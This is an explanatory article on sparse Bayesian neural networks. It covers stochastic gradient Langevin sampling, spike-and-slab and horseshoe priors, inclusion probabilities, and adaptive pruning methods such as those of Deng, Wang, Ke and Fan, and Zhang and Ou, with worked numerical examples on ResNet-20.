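# Learning sparse neural networks during Bayesian training: how much can be removed, and what the result tells us

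## What does it mean to remove weights while sampling from a posterior?

Sparse Bayesian deep learning combines pruning with Bayesian training. Pruning sets many of a neural network's weights to zero, because a trained network often works nearly as well without them. Bayesian training keeps a probability distribution over the weights instead of a single best setting. A method that does both at once treats which weights are zero as another unknown and learns it together with the values of the remaining weights. Engineers want sparse networks because Bayesian networks take a lot of memory and compute. Statisticians also hope to learn how many weights a task needs, and perhaps which ones.

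### Weights, masks and sparsity

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function such as $\max(0,x)$. Training starts from random weights. For each small batch of examples, an optimiser computes a loss, which measures how far the predictions are from the true answers, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (Tasou, Mpakos and colleagues, 2025) explains it at more length for engineers new to the field.

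Weights add up quickly. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, and joining each input to each of 200 units takes 156,800 weights in that one layer. A dense network keeps all of them. A pruning method records which weights it keeps in a mask $m$, a list with a one for each kept weight and a zero for each removed weight, and multiplies the weights by the mask. Qureshi, Benhidour and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Sparse Subnetworks in One Training Cycle via Progressive Magnitude-Based Pruning*, write the sparsity $s$ of a network with $K$ weights as

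$$s = 1-\frac{\lVert m\rVert_0}{K},$$

where $\lVert m\rVert_0$ counts the ones in the mask. The most common way to choose the mask is magnitude pruning: pick a threshold so that the desired share of weights falls below it in absolute value, and set those to zero. It costs almost nothing to compute. It is also a rough guide, since a small weight on a large input can matter more than a large weight on an input that is nearly always zero.

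The running example is ResNet-20, a twenty-layer image classifier from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), which reported 0.27 million parameters for it. It is usually tested on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes. At 90% sparsity, about 27,000 of its roughly 270,000 weights remain, and the compression ratio is 10. The ratio is 20 at 95% sparsity, 50 at 98% and 100 at 99%, so going from 98% to 99% halves the number of remaining weights. It helps to check how each original paper defines the ratio. *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) notes that some authors invert it, so a network with a tenth of its weights left has a ratio of 10 in one paper and 10% in another.

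### A distribution over networks

Ordinary training ends with one setting of the weights, although many other settings would fit the data about as well. Bayesian training starts from a prior $p(\theta)$, a probability distribution over the full list of weights $\theta$ that expresses what is plausible before any data. The default prior is a bell curve centred on zero for every weight. Bayes' rule then turns the prior into the posterior, the distribution after seeing the data $\mathcal D$:

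$$p(\theta\mid\mathcal D)=\frac{p(\mathcal D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(\mathcal D)}.$$

The likelihood, $p(\mathcal D\mid\theta)$, is the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ assigns to the observed answers. The denominator averages the likelihood over every possible setting of the weights, and nobody can compute that average for 270,000 weights.

Predictions come from the whole posterior. Given $S$ posterior samples, or draws, each of them a complete network, the prediction for a new input $x$ is their average:

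$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal D)\approx\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}p\big(y\mid x,\theta^{(s)}\big).$$

Suppose three draws from the posterior give an image probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 of showing a cat. The average is 0.6, and the disagreement between the draws is a sign that the data do not settle the answer. This is why Bayesian methods can improve calibration, the match between stated confidence and the rate at which predictions are right. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, collect several recent cases. In the largest image network among them, with 73 million parameters, sampling gave a calibration error of 0.005 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.014 for a baseline that averages the weights along an optimisation run.

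### Drawing samples with small batches

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws samples from the posterior without computing the intractable denominator. It takes a random walk over weight settings, spending time in each region in proportion to that region's posterior probability. Each step needs only ratios of posterior probabilities or gradients of the log posterior, and the denominator drops out of both. Classical algorithms for networks include Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which gives the walk momentum so that it covers longer distances. These algorithms go through the entire data set at every step, which is slow when the data set is large.

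Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, found a way around the full pass. Their algorithm, SGLD, is SGD with noise added in the right amount, and it started the family known as stochastic gradient MCMC (SG-MCMC). One step is

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\frac{\epsilon_t}{2}\Big(\nabla\log p(\theta_t)+\frac{N}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla\log p(x_{ti}\mid\theta_t)\Big)+\eta_t,\qquad \eta_t\sim\mathcal N(0,\epsilon_t).$$

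- $\theta_t$ is the current setting of all the weights, and $\epsilon_t$ is the step size.
- $\nabla\log p(\theta_t)$ is the gradient of the log prior. For a bell-curve prior it pulls every weight towards zero. A prior that favours sparsity acts on the chain through this term.
- The sum is the gradient of the log likelihood on a batch of $n$ examples out of $N$. The factor $N/n$ scales it up to stand in for the whole data set.
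- $\eta_t$ is fresh Gaussian noise with variance $\epsilon_t$, drawn separately for each weight.

The noise term $\eta_t$ keeps the weights moving, and in the long run the values they take are samples from the posterior. Without it, the update is plain stochastic optimisation and settles at a MAP estimate, the single setting of the weights with the highest posterior density.

Small batches do not spoil the result when the step size is small enough, because the injected noise then outweighs the noise in the batch gradient. If the batch gradient has variance $V$, it contributes a variance of $\epsilon_t^2V/4$ to the step, since it is multiplied by $\epsilon_t/2$. The injected noise contributes $\epsilon_t$, so the ratio of batch noise to injected noise is $\epsilon_tV/4$. If $V$ is 10,000, a step size of 0.01 gives the batch noise 25 times the variance of the injected noise, and the algorithm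 behaves like an optimiser. At a step size of one millionth, the batch noise has only 0.25% of the variance of the injected noise, and the algorithm behaves like a sampler. Welling and Teh therefore shrink the step sizes towards zero, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite and the chain can still travel any distance.

As the steps shrink, the chain moves ever more slowly. Welling and Teh estimate that crossing the posterior takes on the order of $N/n$ steps, about one full pass through the data. Practitioners often use a small fixed step size instead and accept a bias. The size of this bias is hard to determine in a given run because the standard checks for MCMC do not suit these algorithms, as the review *Stochastic gradient Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2019) explains. Welling and Teh's demonstrations were small, among them a model with two parameters and a logistic regression on 123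 features, so they give little evidence of how closely the draws follow the posterior of a neural network.

Work on sparse networks often uses two variations of stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC) adds momentum. Many authors also divide the variance of the injected noise by a number $\tau$, the inverse temperature. At $\tau=1$ the chain targets the posterior. At larger values it targets the posterior raised to the power $\tau$, which is more sharply peaked around the best-fitting weights, so the draws differ less from one another than true posterior draws would. When $\tau$ is very large, the chain is called "cold" and behaves much like an optimiser with a little added noise.

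Sampling was once considered hopelessly slow, and specialists now disagree about how far that still holds. Sommer and Rügamer argue that once an optimiser has found a good starting point for each chain, sampling takes roughly as long as the optimisation did. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) reports that MCMC needed about a hundred times as many operations as its main rival, variational inference. That figure comes from a different procedure, a full-data form of HMC with 100 warm-up iterations and 50 retained samples, and Sommer and Rügamer are dismissive of such samplers in high dimensions. They also concede that nobody can guarantee that a chain in a large network has converged.

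Variational inference replaces the random walk with optimisation. It picks a simple family of distributions, usually an independent bell curve for each weight, and adjusts the curves to be as close as possible to the posterior, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In practice, the optimiser does this by maximising the evidence lower bound, which increases with fit to the data and decreases with distance from the prior. Each weight needs a mean and a spread, so the number of learnable parameters doubles, as *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) notes. The same review cites full-data HMC runs that serve as a reference posterior, and approximations that need less computation often differ substantially from it. Variational dropout and Hubin and Storvik's LBBNN are sparse variational methods.

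### Priors that favour zeros

A Gaussian prior does not produce sparsity. It pulls each weight toward zero with a strength proportional to the weight's size, so the pull vanishes as the weight approaches zero, and the posterior has many small weights but none that are exactly zero. Statisticians faced the same problem in linear regression, where a study might measure tens of thousands of genes of which only a handful matter, and the priors they designed for it are now also used in neural networks.

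The most direct design is the spike-and-slab prior. For each weight $\theta_j$ it imagines a biased coin $\gamma_j$ that comes up one with probability $\pi$, the prior inclusion probability. If the coin shows one, the weight comes from a wide distribution, the slab. If it shows zero, the weight is exactly zero:

$$p(\theta_j)=(1-\pi)\,\delta_0(\theta_j)+\pi\,p_{\text{slab}}(\theta_j),$$

where $\delta_0$ is a point mass, a distribution with all its probability on the single value zero. The coins $\gamma_1,\dots,\gamma_K$ together are a mask. With $\pi=0.1$, the prior expects ResNet-20 to use about 27,000 weights, and the data can move that number up or down. Researchers can also put a prior on $\pi$ itself and learn the general level of sparsity from the data.

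Exact zeros matter for weights that the training data do not inform. Suppose a pixel at the edge of a handwritten digit is blank in every training image. The likelihood does not depend on the weights attached to that pixel, so their posterior is the same as their prior. Under a bell-curve prior, every draw gives those weights random values, which can cause errors if the pixel contains noise in a test image. Under the spike-and-slab prior with $\pi=0.1$, each such weight is exactly zero, and so passes on no noise, in nine draws out of ten on average. Arnstad, Storvik and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes*, give this as one reason why sparse Bayesian networks can withstand noisy inputs better than dense ones.

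Bai, Ročková and George (2020) report in *Spike-and-Slab Meets LASSO* that statisticians often regard the point-mass spike-and-slab prior as the ideal for sparse problems, but that it can require a prohibitive amount of computation. A sampler has to move among the $2^K$ possible masks for $K$ weights. SGLD has a more immediate problem, because its update needs the gradient of the log prior and a point mass has no gradient. Sticky samplers avoid this problem by holding a weight at zero for a random time whenever its path crosses zero.

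Another solution is to blur the spike. In the continuous version, the point mass becomes a narrow distribution around zero, and the whole prior is smooth enough for gradient methods. Bai and colleagues trace the idea to George and McCulloch, who used two bell curves, one very narrow and one very wide. The version that matters most for sampled networks has a Laplace spike and a Gaussian slab:

$$p(\theta_j)=(1-\pi)\,\frac{1}{2b}e^{-|\theta_j|/b}+\pi\,\mathcal N(\theta_j;0,v).$$

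The Laplace prior has a sharp peak at zero, and its scale $b$ sets its width. It pulls each weight toward zero with constant strength $1/b$, however small the weight is, so it holds weights near zero better than a bell curve does. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2019) used this prior for the adaptive sampler in *An Adaptive Empirical Bayesian Method for Sparse Deep Learning* and re-estimated the prior's settings while the chain ran.

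Global-local shrinkage priors do without the coin altogether. The best known is the horseshoe, which Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik (2026), in *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks*, write in a form where groups of weights can share a scale. With a separate scale for each weight it reads

$$\theta_j\sim\mathcal N(0,\tau_g^2\lambda_j^2),\qquad \lambda_j\sim C^+(0,1),\qquad \tau_g\sim C^+(0,\tau_0^2).$$

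Here $C^+$ is the half-Cauchy distribution, which takes positive values and occasionally produces very large ones. The global scale $\tau_g$ is small and shrinks all the weights towards zero. Each weight also has its own local scale $\lambda_j$, and when $\lambda_j$ is very large, the weight can stay far from zero.

In a toy problem with one noisy measurement per unknown and noise of variance one, the estimate of the unknown is $(1-\kappa_j)$ times the measurement, where $\kappa_j=1/(1+\tau_g^2\lambda_j^2)$. If $\tau_g\lambda_j$ is 0.1, $\kappa_j$ is 0.99 and the estimate keeps 1% of the measurement. If $\tau_g\lambda_j$ is 10, the estimate keeps 99%. When $\tau_g$ is one, the prior density of $\kappa_j$ is highest near 0 and 1 and lowest in the middle, and this U shape gives the horseshoe prior its name.

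Shrinking a weight to 1% of its value does not make it zero. *The Horseshoe Estimator* (2014) notes that the horseshoe prior has no point mass at zero and that none of its estimates will be exactly zero. Getting a sparse network from it therefore requires choosing a cut-off and pruning the weights below it. One candidate for the quantity to compare with the cut-off is the posterior mean of $1-\kappa_j$, which *Lasso Meets Horseshoe* (2017) treats as a stand-in for the inclusion probability. This interpretation is well justified in the toy problem, where each weight has its own measurement. In a network, no weight does, and the choice of cut-off is more a matter of judgement.

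### The probability that a weight is in use

The continuous spike-and-slab prior has the same limitation, since a narrow Laplace spike produces small weights and never zeros. But it does supply a number to base the cut-off on. Given the current value of a weight, how likely is it that the value came from the slab? Bayes' rule, applied to the coin $\gamma_j$, gives

$$P(\gamma_j=1\mid\theta_j)=\frac{\pi\,\mathcal N(\theta_j;0,v)}{\pi\,\mathcal N(\theta_j;0,v)+(1-\pi)\,\frac{1}{2b}e^{-|\theta_j|/b}}.$$

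The numerator is the probability of drawing the slab times the slab's density at $\theta_j$, and the denominator adds the same product for the spike. The training data do not appear in the formula because the likelihood depends on the weights and not on the coins, so the data affect the coin's probability only through the value of $\theta_j$.

The table uses a Laplace scale $b=0.1$, a standard normal slab ($v=1$) and a prior inclusion probability $\pi=0.1$. Its last column gives the size of the prior gradient in the SGLD update, which is how strongly this prior pulls the weight towards zero.

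| Weight | Spike: 0.9 × density | Slab: 0.1 × density | Inclusion probability | Pull towards zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.73 | 0.040 | 0.01 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.030 | 0.035 | 0.54 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.024 | 0.99 | 1.1 |

At 0.05 the spike's density is about 7.6 times the slab's, and the prior odds of nine to one against inclusion raise this to nearly 70 to one. At 0.5 the slab's density is ten times the spike's, barely enough to outweigh the prior odds. At 1 it is a thousand times the spike's, and the prior odds hardly matter. The pull follows the same pattern because it is an average of the spike's constant pull of 10 and the slab's weaker pull, weighted by the inclusion probability. The pull is nearly at the spike's full strength for a weight that the data do not hold in place, and about a tenth of that for one that the data have moved out to 1. Sparsity is learned during sampling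 through this feedback. Bai and colleagues describe the same selective shrinkage for a prior whose spike and slab are both Laplace distributions.

With these settings the inclusion probability passes one half at a weight of about 0.48. That crossing point depends heavily on the prior, so an inclusion probability means little unless the prior is also given. Raising $\pi$ to 0.5 moves the crossing point to 0.26, and narrowing the spike to a scale of 0.01, with $\pi$ back at 0.1, moves it to 0.07.

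The formula applies to one value of one weight, but that value changes from draw to draw, so averaging the result over the draws gives the posterior inclusion probability in the usual sense of the term. If the three rows of the table were three draws of the same weight, its inclusion probability would be 0.51. Under the exact prior, the inclusion probability is the share of draws in which the weight is not zero, so no formula is needed. According to Bai and colleagues, a common rule in regression is to keep variables whose inclusion probability is above 0.5.

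### Pruning afterwards or learning the zeros

The older approach is to train a dense network, prune it, and often train what remains a little more. According to *Theoretical Compression Bounds for Wide Multilayer Perceptrons* (2025), the main attraction of pruning a finished network is that it avoids further training. The alternative is to prune during training, so that the surviving weights can adjust to each removal. The same paper judges that this often compresses networks most but takes more computation. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a study of very sparse language models, also describes the results of pruning during training as consistently stronger. In a recent non-Bayesian example, Qureshi and colleagues increased the sparsity of ResNet-18, a larger relative of ResNet-20, linearly over one training run. They reached 95.12% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 72.9% of the weights removed, against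 90.5% for a method that trains, prunes and retrains over many cycles. Some of that gap may come from the training recipe, since they took the 90.5% figure from an earlier publication.

Bayesian training can represent uncertainty about which weights to remove, as well as about the values of those that remain. Vadera, Cobb and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Parameter Sparsity on Stochastic Gradient MCMC Methods*, choose a mask first, by repeated pruning or at random, and then run SGHMC on the weights it keeps. Their draws come from $p(\theta\mid\mathcal D,m)$, the posterior for that one mask, so they all share the same zeros and don't reflect uncertainty about the mask. Sampling under a spike-and-slab prior targets $p(\theta,m\mid\mathcal D)$, the joint posterior of weights and masks, so one draw may keep a weight that another sets to zero.

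When two inputs carry almost the same information, a network can use either one. Pruning after training keeps the input that happened to end up with larger weights, and the result doesn't show that the other would have worked as well. A sampler that moves freely between masks keeps the first input in about half its draws and the second in the other half. Both inclusion probabilities are then near 0.5, which correctly reflects the ambiguity. But a rule that removes inputs with probabilities below 0.5 can remove both. If each has a probability of 0.48, the pruned network loses information that as many as 96% of the draws used.

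### What the zeros save

The most obvious reason to want sparsity in a Bayesian network is storage, since every draw is a complete copy of the weights. At four bytes per weight, one ResNet-20 takes about 1.1 megabytes and 100 draws take 108 megabytes. Removing 90% of the weights saves less than a factor of ten, because a sparse file must also record which weights it holds. The simplest scheme in *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) uses one bit per original weight for this. A draw of ResNet-20 then takes 108 kilobytes for the kept values and 34 for the mask, a saving of a factor of 7.6. If all 100 draws share one mask, it is stored only once and the factor is almost exactly ten. Letting the mask change between draws therefore takes extra space, although for sparsity above 80% the same survey recommends a more compact scheme that stores the distances between kept weights.

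Prediction is slow because each new input has to pass through every draw. Vadera and colleagues consider a small Nvidia board that runs object detectors at 5 to 40 images a second. With 100 draws, the rate would fall to between 0.05 and 0.4 images a second, or up to 20 seconds per image. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that prediction with recent sampled networks takes up to 1000 times as much computation as with an ordinary network. They regard this as the main practical obstacle now that sampling itself takes less computation, and they prefer to address it by condensing many draws into a few good ones. Sparsity instead reduces the computation for each draw, and the two approaches can be combined. The speedup is less than proportional to the number of weights removed, however, because processors are built for dense blocks of numbers. Vadera and colleagues cite specially written software that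 ran image networks with about 90% of their weights removed 3.1 to 7.3 times faster on Intel processors.

Removing weights may also help the chain mix. Chains mix poorly in large spaces, meaning that they stay near their starting point for a long time, and a network with a tenth of the weights has a tenth of the dimensions to explore. Vadera and colleagues present better mixing as a possible benefit of sampling with a fixed mask. The benefit is less certain for a sampler that learns the mask, because it must also move between masks, and ResNet-20 has $2^{270{,}000}$ of them.

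## How do stochastic gradient samplers learn which weights to keep?

Stochastic gradient samplers cannot use a point mass at zero, so most of them learn or choose how strongly to push each weight towards zero, then remove the weights that end up small. Deng and colleagues worked this idea out in the most detail. Their adaptive empirical Bayesian method alternates between taking one SGLD or SGHMC step on the weights and re-estimating the prior's settings from the weights it has just drawn. "Empirical" means that the data determine these settings, which a fully Bayesian method would treat as uncertain.

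### One iteration of the adaptive method

The prior on a weight $\theta_j$ in layer $l$ is a mixture of a Laplace spike with scale $\sigma v_0$ and a Gaussian slab with variance $\sigma^2v_1$. The user chooses $v_0$ and $v_1$, and the algorithm learns the common scale $\sigma$ and the layer's prior inclusion probability $\pi_l$. In regression, $\sigma$ is also the standard deviation of the noise in the targets, while in classification it only sets the scale of the prior.

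The algorithm stores three extra numbers for each weight: an inclusion probability $\rho_j$ and two penalty strengths, $\kappa_{0j}$ for the spike and $\kappa_{1j}$ for the slab. They enter the weight step, written here for SGLD:

$$\theta_j\leftarrow\theta_j+\frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big(g_j-\frac{\kappa_{0j}}{\sigma}\,\mathrm{sign}(\theta_j)-\frac{\kappa_{1j}}{\sigma^2}\,\theta_j\Big)+\eta_j,\qquad \eta_j\sim\mathcal N(0,\epsilon/\tau).$$

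Here $g_j$ is the gradient of the log likelihood, scaled up from the batch to the whole data set. The next two terms pull the weight towards zero, the first with constant strength and the second in proportion to the weight's size. The algorithm then updates the settings one after another:

$$\begin{aligned}
\rho_j&\leftarrow(1-\omega)\,\rho_j+\omega\,P(\gamma_j=1\mid\theta_j)\\
\kappa_{0j}&\leftarrow(1-\omega)\,\kappa_{0j}+\omega\,(1-\rho_j)/v_0\\
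\kappa_{1j}&\leftarrow(1-\omega)\,\kappa_{1j}+\omega\,\rho_j/v_1\\
\sigma&\leftarrow(1-\omega)\,\sigma+\omega\,\hat\sigma\\
\pi_l&\leftarrow(1-\omega)\,\pi_l+\omega\,\frac{\sum_j\rho_j+(a-1)}{p_l+(a-1)+(c-1)}
\end{aligned}$$

- $\omega$ is a step size between 0 and 1. Each setting moves a fraction $\omega$ of the way from its old value to a new estimate. This technique is known as stochastic approximation.
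- $P(\gamma_j=1\mid\theta_j)$ is the probability, by Bayes' rule, that the current value of the weight came from the slab.
- $\hat\sigma$ is the positive root of a quadratic equation. In regression it grows with the squared prediction error and with the size of the weights.
- $p_l$ is the number of weights in the layer. The constants $a$ and $c$ come from the prior on $\pi_l$ and work like imaginary weights: $a-1$ of them in use and $c-1$ out of use.

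Once the penalty strengths have caught up with $\rho_j$, the total pull on a weight is

$$\frac{1-\rho_j}{\sigma v_0}+\frac{\rho_j\,|\theta_j|}{\sigma^2v_1}.$$

As $\rho_j$ falls, the first term grows, so the feedback loop of the fixed prior still drives small weights towards zero. A second loop acts across the whole layer. When $\rho_j$ falls for many weights, the sum of the $\rho_j$ falls and lowers $\pi_l$, so every other weight must be larger to be kept. The table shows the effect on a weight of 0.3 and a weight of 1 as the layer's rate drops, using settings from one of the regression experiments ($\sigma=1$, $v_0=0.1$, $v_1=10$).

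| Layer's rate $\pi_l$ | Weight 0.3: inclusion probability | Weight 0.3: pull | Weight 1: inclusion probability | Weight 1: pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 6.7 | 0.998 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 9.5 | 0.98 | 0.27 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 9.9 | 0.84 | 1.7 |

The pull toward zero on the small weight soon reaches almost the full strength of the spike, which is 10. The pull on the larger weight stays weak, but it still grows fourteenfold between the first row and the last.

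How far $\pi_l$ can move depends on $a$ and $c$. The regression has 1,000 inputs and uses $a=1$ and $c=1000$, which has the same effect as adding 999 unused weights. If three weights are in use, the new estimate of $\pi_l$ is 3/1999, or 0.0015, and a weight then has to exceed about 1.02 before its inclusion probability passes one half. The handwritten-digit experiment uses the number of weights in the layer for both $a$ and $c$, so the estimate always stays between one third and two thirds. The algorithm could still learn which weights to penalise, but it had little room to learn how sparse the layer should be.

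### Why the updates are gradual

The regression has 100 observations and 1,000 inputs, of which only three matter, with true coefficients near 3, 2 and 1. Deng and colleagues drew 500,000 samples while shrinking $\omega$ from about 0.08 to 0.001. Each new sample therefore changes the settings noticeably early on, but by the end a setting reflects roughly the last thousand samples.

Two simpler algorithms did worse than gradual updating. Plain SGLD, which never updates the prior's settings, fitted the training data but had a mean squared error of 88.9 on the test set. With $\omega=1$, so that only the latest draw counts, the error was 6.9. Gradual updating reduced it to 4.4, and the lowest error to expect is about 3, the variance of the noise in the answers. The version with $\omega=1$ found the three relevant inputs but underestimated their coefficients, because the spike's constant pull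 toward zero still applied to them. With this version, a useful weight that happens to be near zero in the early draws gets the full pull at once and may never grow large enough to escape it. A gradual update leaves time for the data to move the weight away from zero.

The version with $\omega=1$ did worse, even though it is closer to sampling under the spike-and-slab prior. When $\sigma$ and $\pi_l$ are held fixed, its pull is the exact gradient of the log of the mixture, apart from a short lag. Gradual updating replaces this with an average over past draws.

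### What the convergence theorem guarantees

The theorem treats the settings $\psi=(\rho,\kappa,\sigma,\pi)$ as one long vector. Let $G_\psi(\theta)$ be the new estimate of the settings that the algorithm computes from a draw $\theta$. The algorithm looks for a fixed point $\psi^*$, at which the settings equal the average of their own new estimates over the posterior that they produce:

$$\psi^*=\int G_{\psi^*}(\theta)\,p(\theta\mid\mathcal D,\psi^*)\,d\theta.$$

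Under the theorem's assumptions, the expected squared distance between the settings and $\psi^*$ after $k$ steps is at most a constant times $k^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the exponent of $\omega$'s decay. The regression uses $\alpha=0.7$, so reducing the bound tenfold takes about 27 times as many steps. By a corollary, as the SGLD step size goes to zero and the number of steps to infinity, the weight draws come from the posterior that matches $\psi^*$, raised to the power $\tau$.

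That posterior contains no uncertainty about the settings, and Deng and colleagues say they ignore this uncertainty to save computation. Since the $\rho_j$ are among the settings, the uncertainty about the mask also drops out. Once the algorithm has settled, each weight has a fixed elastic-net penalty, which combines a constant pull toward zero with a pull proportional to the weight's size. For a weight with $\rho_j=0.5$, $\sigma=1$ and $v_0=0.1$, the pull under the mixture prior would be nearly 10 close to zero and almost none far from zero, while under the settled penalty it is about 5 everywhere. So the limiting distribution differs from the spike-and-slab posterior, even though the method starts from a spike-and-slab prior.

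The assumptions are also demanding. One requires that the average update always points towards a single $\psi^*$, wherever the settings are. Two self-reinforcing loops could easily produce several stable points, which this assumption rules out. Another requires a smooth log posterior, but the Laplace penalty has a kink at zero, where the method sends most of the weights. A third concerns the solution of an equation that describes how the chain's noise averages out, and the paper leaves its verification to future work. The theorem also covers only the algorithm without pruning.

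### How the ResNet experiments made the cut

In the ResNet-20 runs, Deng and colleagues prune weights by magnitude rather than by inclusion probability $\rho_j$, which they say is popular among Bayesians but takes extra tuning to reach a target sparsity in a complicated network. The user chooses a final sparsity $S$, and after $e$ epochs (passes through the training data) the algorithm sets the smallest weights to zero until the sparsity is $S(1-0.99^e)$. For a target of 90%, this gives 57% after 100 epochs, 78% after 200 and 89% after 500, out of 1,000 in total. The learned probabilities affect which weights are small at the time of pruning, but the algorithm does not use them directly to choose which weights to remove or how many.

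In the published settings for 30%, 70% and 90% sparsity, the Gaussian slab is narrower than the Laplace spike, the opposite of what the names suggest. The parameters $v_0$ and $v_1$ were tuned separately for each sparsity, and at 90% they are $v_0=0.005$ and $v_1=0.00001$. The spike then has a scale of $0.005\sigma$, and the slab has a standard deviation of only about $0.003\sigma$. With $\pi_l=0.5$, a weight of $0.001\sigma$ has $\rho_j=0.59$, and a weight ten times larger has $\rho_j=0.06$. Here $\rho_j$ is still the probability that the Gaussian penalty dominates, as defined, but it is higher for small weights, so reading it as the probability that a weight is in use would be backwards.

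These runs also do not sample the posterior in the usual sense. The inverse temperature $\tau$ starts at 1,000 and grows by 0.5% every epoch to about 147,000. At that point the injected noise has less than 0.3% of the standard deviation needed for true posterior sampling, and the reported results are for the best single network instead of an average over draws. The learned penalty still improved accuracy over the same procedure with fixed settings, by 1.1 percentage points with 90% of the weights removed but by less than 0.2 at 30% sparsity. These figures are evidence that the penalty is a good adaptive regulariser, but they provide little information about the quality of the posterior samples.

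### Other ways to divide the work

Other methods also use stochastic gradient samplers but change parts of the procedure. *Bayesian Sparse learning with preconditioned stochastic gradient MCMC and its applications* (Wang, Deng and Lin, 2020) improves the adaptive method's sampler by preconditioning it. *On the optimization and pruning for Bayesian deep learning* (Ke and Fan, 2022) replaces the graded inclusion probabilities with on/off switches. *Learning Sparse Structured Ensembles with SG-MCMC and Network Pruning* (Zhang and Ou, 2018) prunes only after the chain has finished. The last row of the table is a generic design that needs no special prior.

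| Method | What the chain samples | What an optimiser fits | When and how weights go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Weights | Inclusion probabilities, penalties, $\sigma$, layer rates | During the run, by magnitude, to a preset sparsity |
| Wang and colleagues | Weights, each with its own step size | The same settings, plus the step sizes | During the run, by magnitude, to a preset sparsity |
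| Ke and Fan | Weights | An on/off switch for each group of weights, plus step sizes | During the run, whole channels, by a tuned threshold |
| Zhang and Ou | Weights, under a fixed prior | The surviving weights of each draw | After the run, by magnitude, separately for each draw |
| Sample, prune, resample | Weights, in two separate chains | Nothing | Between the two chains |

#### A separate step size for each weight

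SGLD uses one step size for all weights. If the posterior is narrow in one direction and wide in another, the step has to be small enough for the narrow direction, and the chain crawls along the wide one. Wang and colleagues met this problem in networks that predict how fluid flows through uneven ground, where the last layer has a very large number of weights. They borrowed a remedy from the optimiser RMSprop and kept a running average $V_t$ of each weight's squared gradient $g_t^2$:

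$$V_t=\alpha_tV_{t-1}+(1-\alpha_t)\,g_t^2.$$

They divide each weight's step by roughly $\sqrt{V_t}$, so if one weight's gradients are typically 100 times larger than another's, the same gradient produces a step 1/100 as long. They rescale the injected noise to match.

A step size that depends on the current weights distorts the distribution unless the sampler adds a correction term, which is awkward to compute. An earlier sampler dropped the correction and kept $\alpha$ constant, which left a permanent error of order $(1-\alpha)^2/\alpha^3$. Wang and colleagues also drop it but let $\alpha_t$ approach one. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes that expression about 130 times smaller. As $\alpha_t$ approaches one, the running average hardly changes, so each weight's step size is almost constant, and a constant step size needs no correction. The prior's settings are updated as in the 2019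 method, so this version also fails to account for the mask.

#### Switching between weak and strong decay

Ke and Fan use a mixture of two Gaussians and give each small filter in a convolutional network one coin, so that its weights stand or fall together. Let $\delta_1$ be the precision (one over the variance) of the slab and $\delta_0$ the much larger precision of the spike. When a filter's mean squared weight falls below a threshold, the algorithm sets its coin to zero and applies the strong decay $\delta_0$. Otherwise it applies the weak decay $\delta_1$. If both states are equally likely beforehand, the threshold is

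$$\frac{1}{\delta_0-\delta_1}\log\frac{\delta_0}{\delta_1}.$$

With $\delta_1=10$ and $\delta_0=1000$, for example, a filter whose typical weight magnitude is below 0.068 gets a hundred times the decay of a filter above that threshold. In practice, the threshold is tuned directly.

They describe the scheme as MCMC inside an expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between averaging over unknown quantities and optimising the rest. Here the unknown quantities are the weights. The average should run over their posterior, but the algorithm uses only the current draw, so the coin can flip back at the next step. Unlike $\rho_j$ in the adaptive method, the coin flip does not accumulate information from earlier steps. It either keeps a weight or drops it entirely.

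A Gaussian penalty never produces an exact zero, so the algorithm needs a second threshold to remove weights. While training ResNet-18, Ke and Fan noticed that in many channels (the feature maps that pass between layers) all the weights shrank to a narrow band around zero. These channels rarely recovered, even when the learning rate jumped back up at the start of a new cycle. The algorithm removes a channel when the gap between its largest and smallest absolute weight falls below a tuned value, and the default version never restores it. The rule assumes that weights close to each other are also close to zero. This assumption failed in fully connected networks, so Ke and Fan switched to a rule based on squared weights there.

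Permanent removal could make early mistakes irreversible. To check, Ke and Fan also ran a version that keeps a dense copy of the network and lets pruned weights return. In averages over three runs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the two versions never differed by more than 0.3 percentage points of accuracy. Early removal therefore seems to do little harm to accuracy, though the comparison does not show that both versions kept the same channels. For large networks, Ke and Fan also sample at a very low temperature, which amounts to raising the posterior to the power $N$, the number of training examples (50,000 on CIFAR-10).

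#### Pruning each draw separately

Zhang and Ou run SGLD under a group-lasso prior with a fixed strength $\lambda$:

$$p(\theta)\propto\exp\Big(-\lambda\sum_g\sqrt{d_g}\,\lVert\theta_g\rVert_2\Big),$$

where $\theta_g$ is a group of $d_g$ weights. The prior pulls on the group as a whole with a strength of $\lambda\sqrt{d_g}$, however small its weights have become, so weak groups keep shrinking together. In a simple feed-forward network a group holds all the outgoing weights of one unit. When they are all zero, the unit has no effect and can go. After pruning to 90% sparsity, one draw of a digit classifier had kept 380 of its 784 inputs, 128 of 300 units in the first hidden layer and 24 of 100 in the second.

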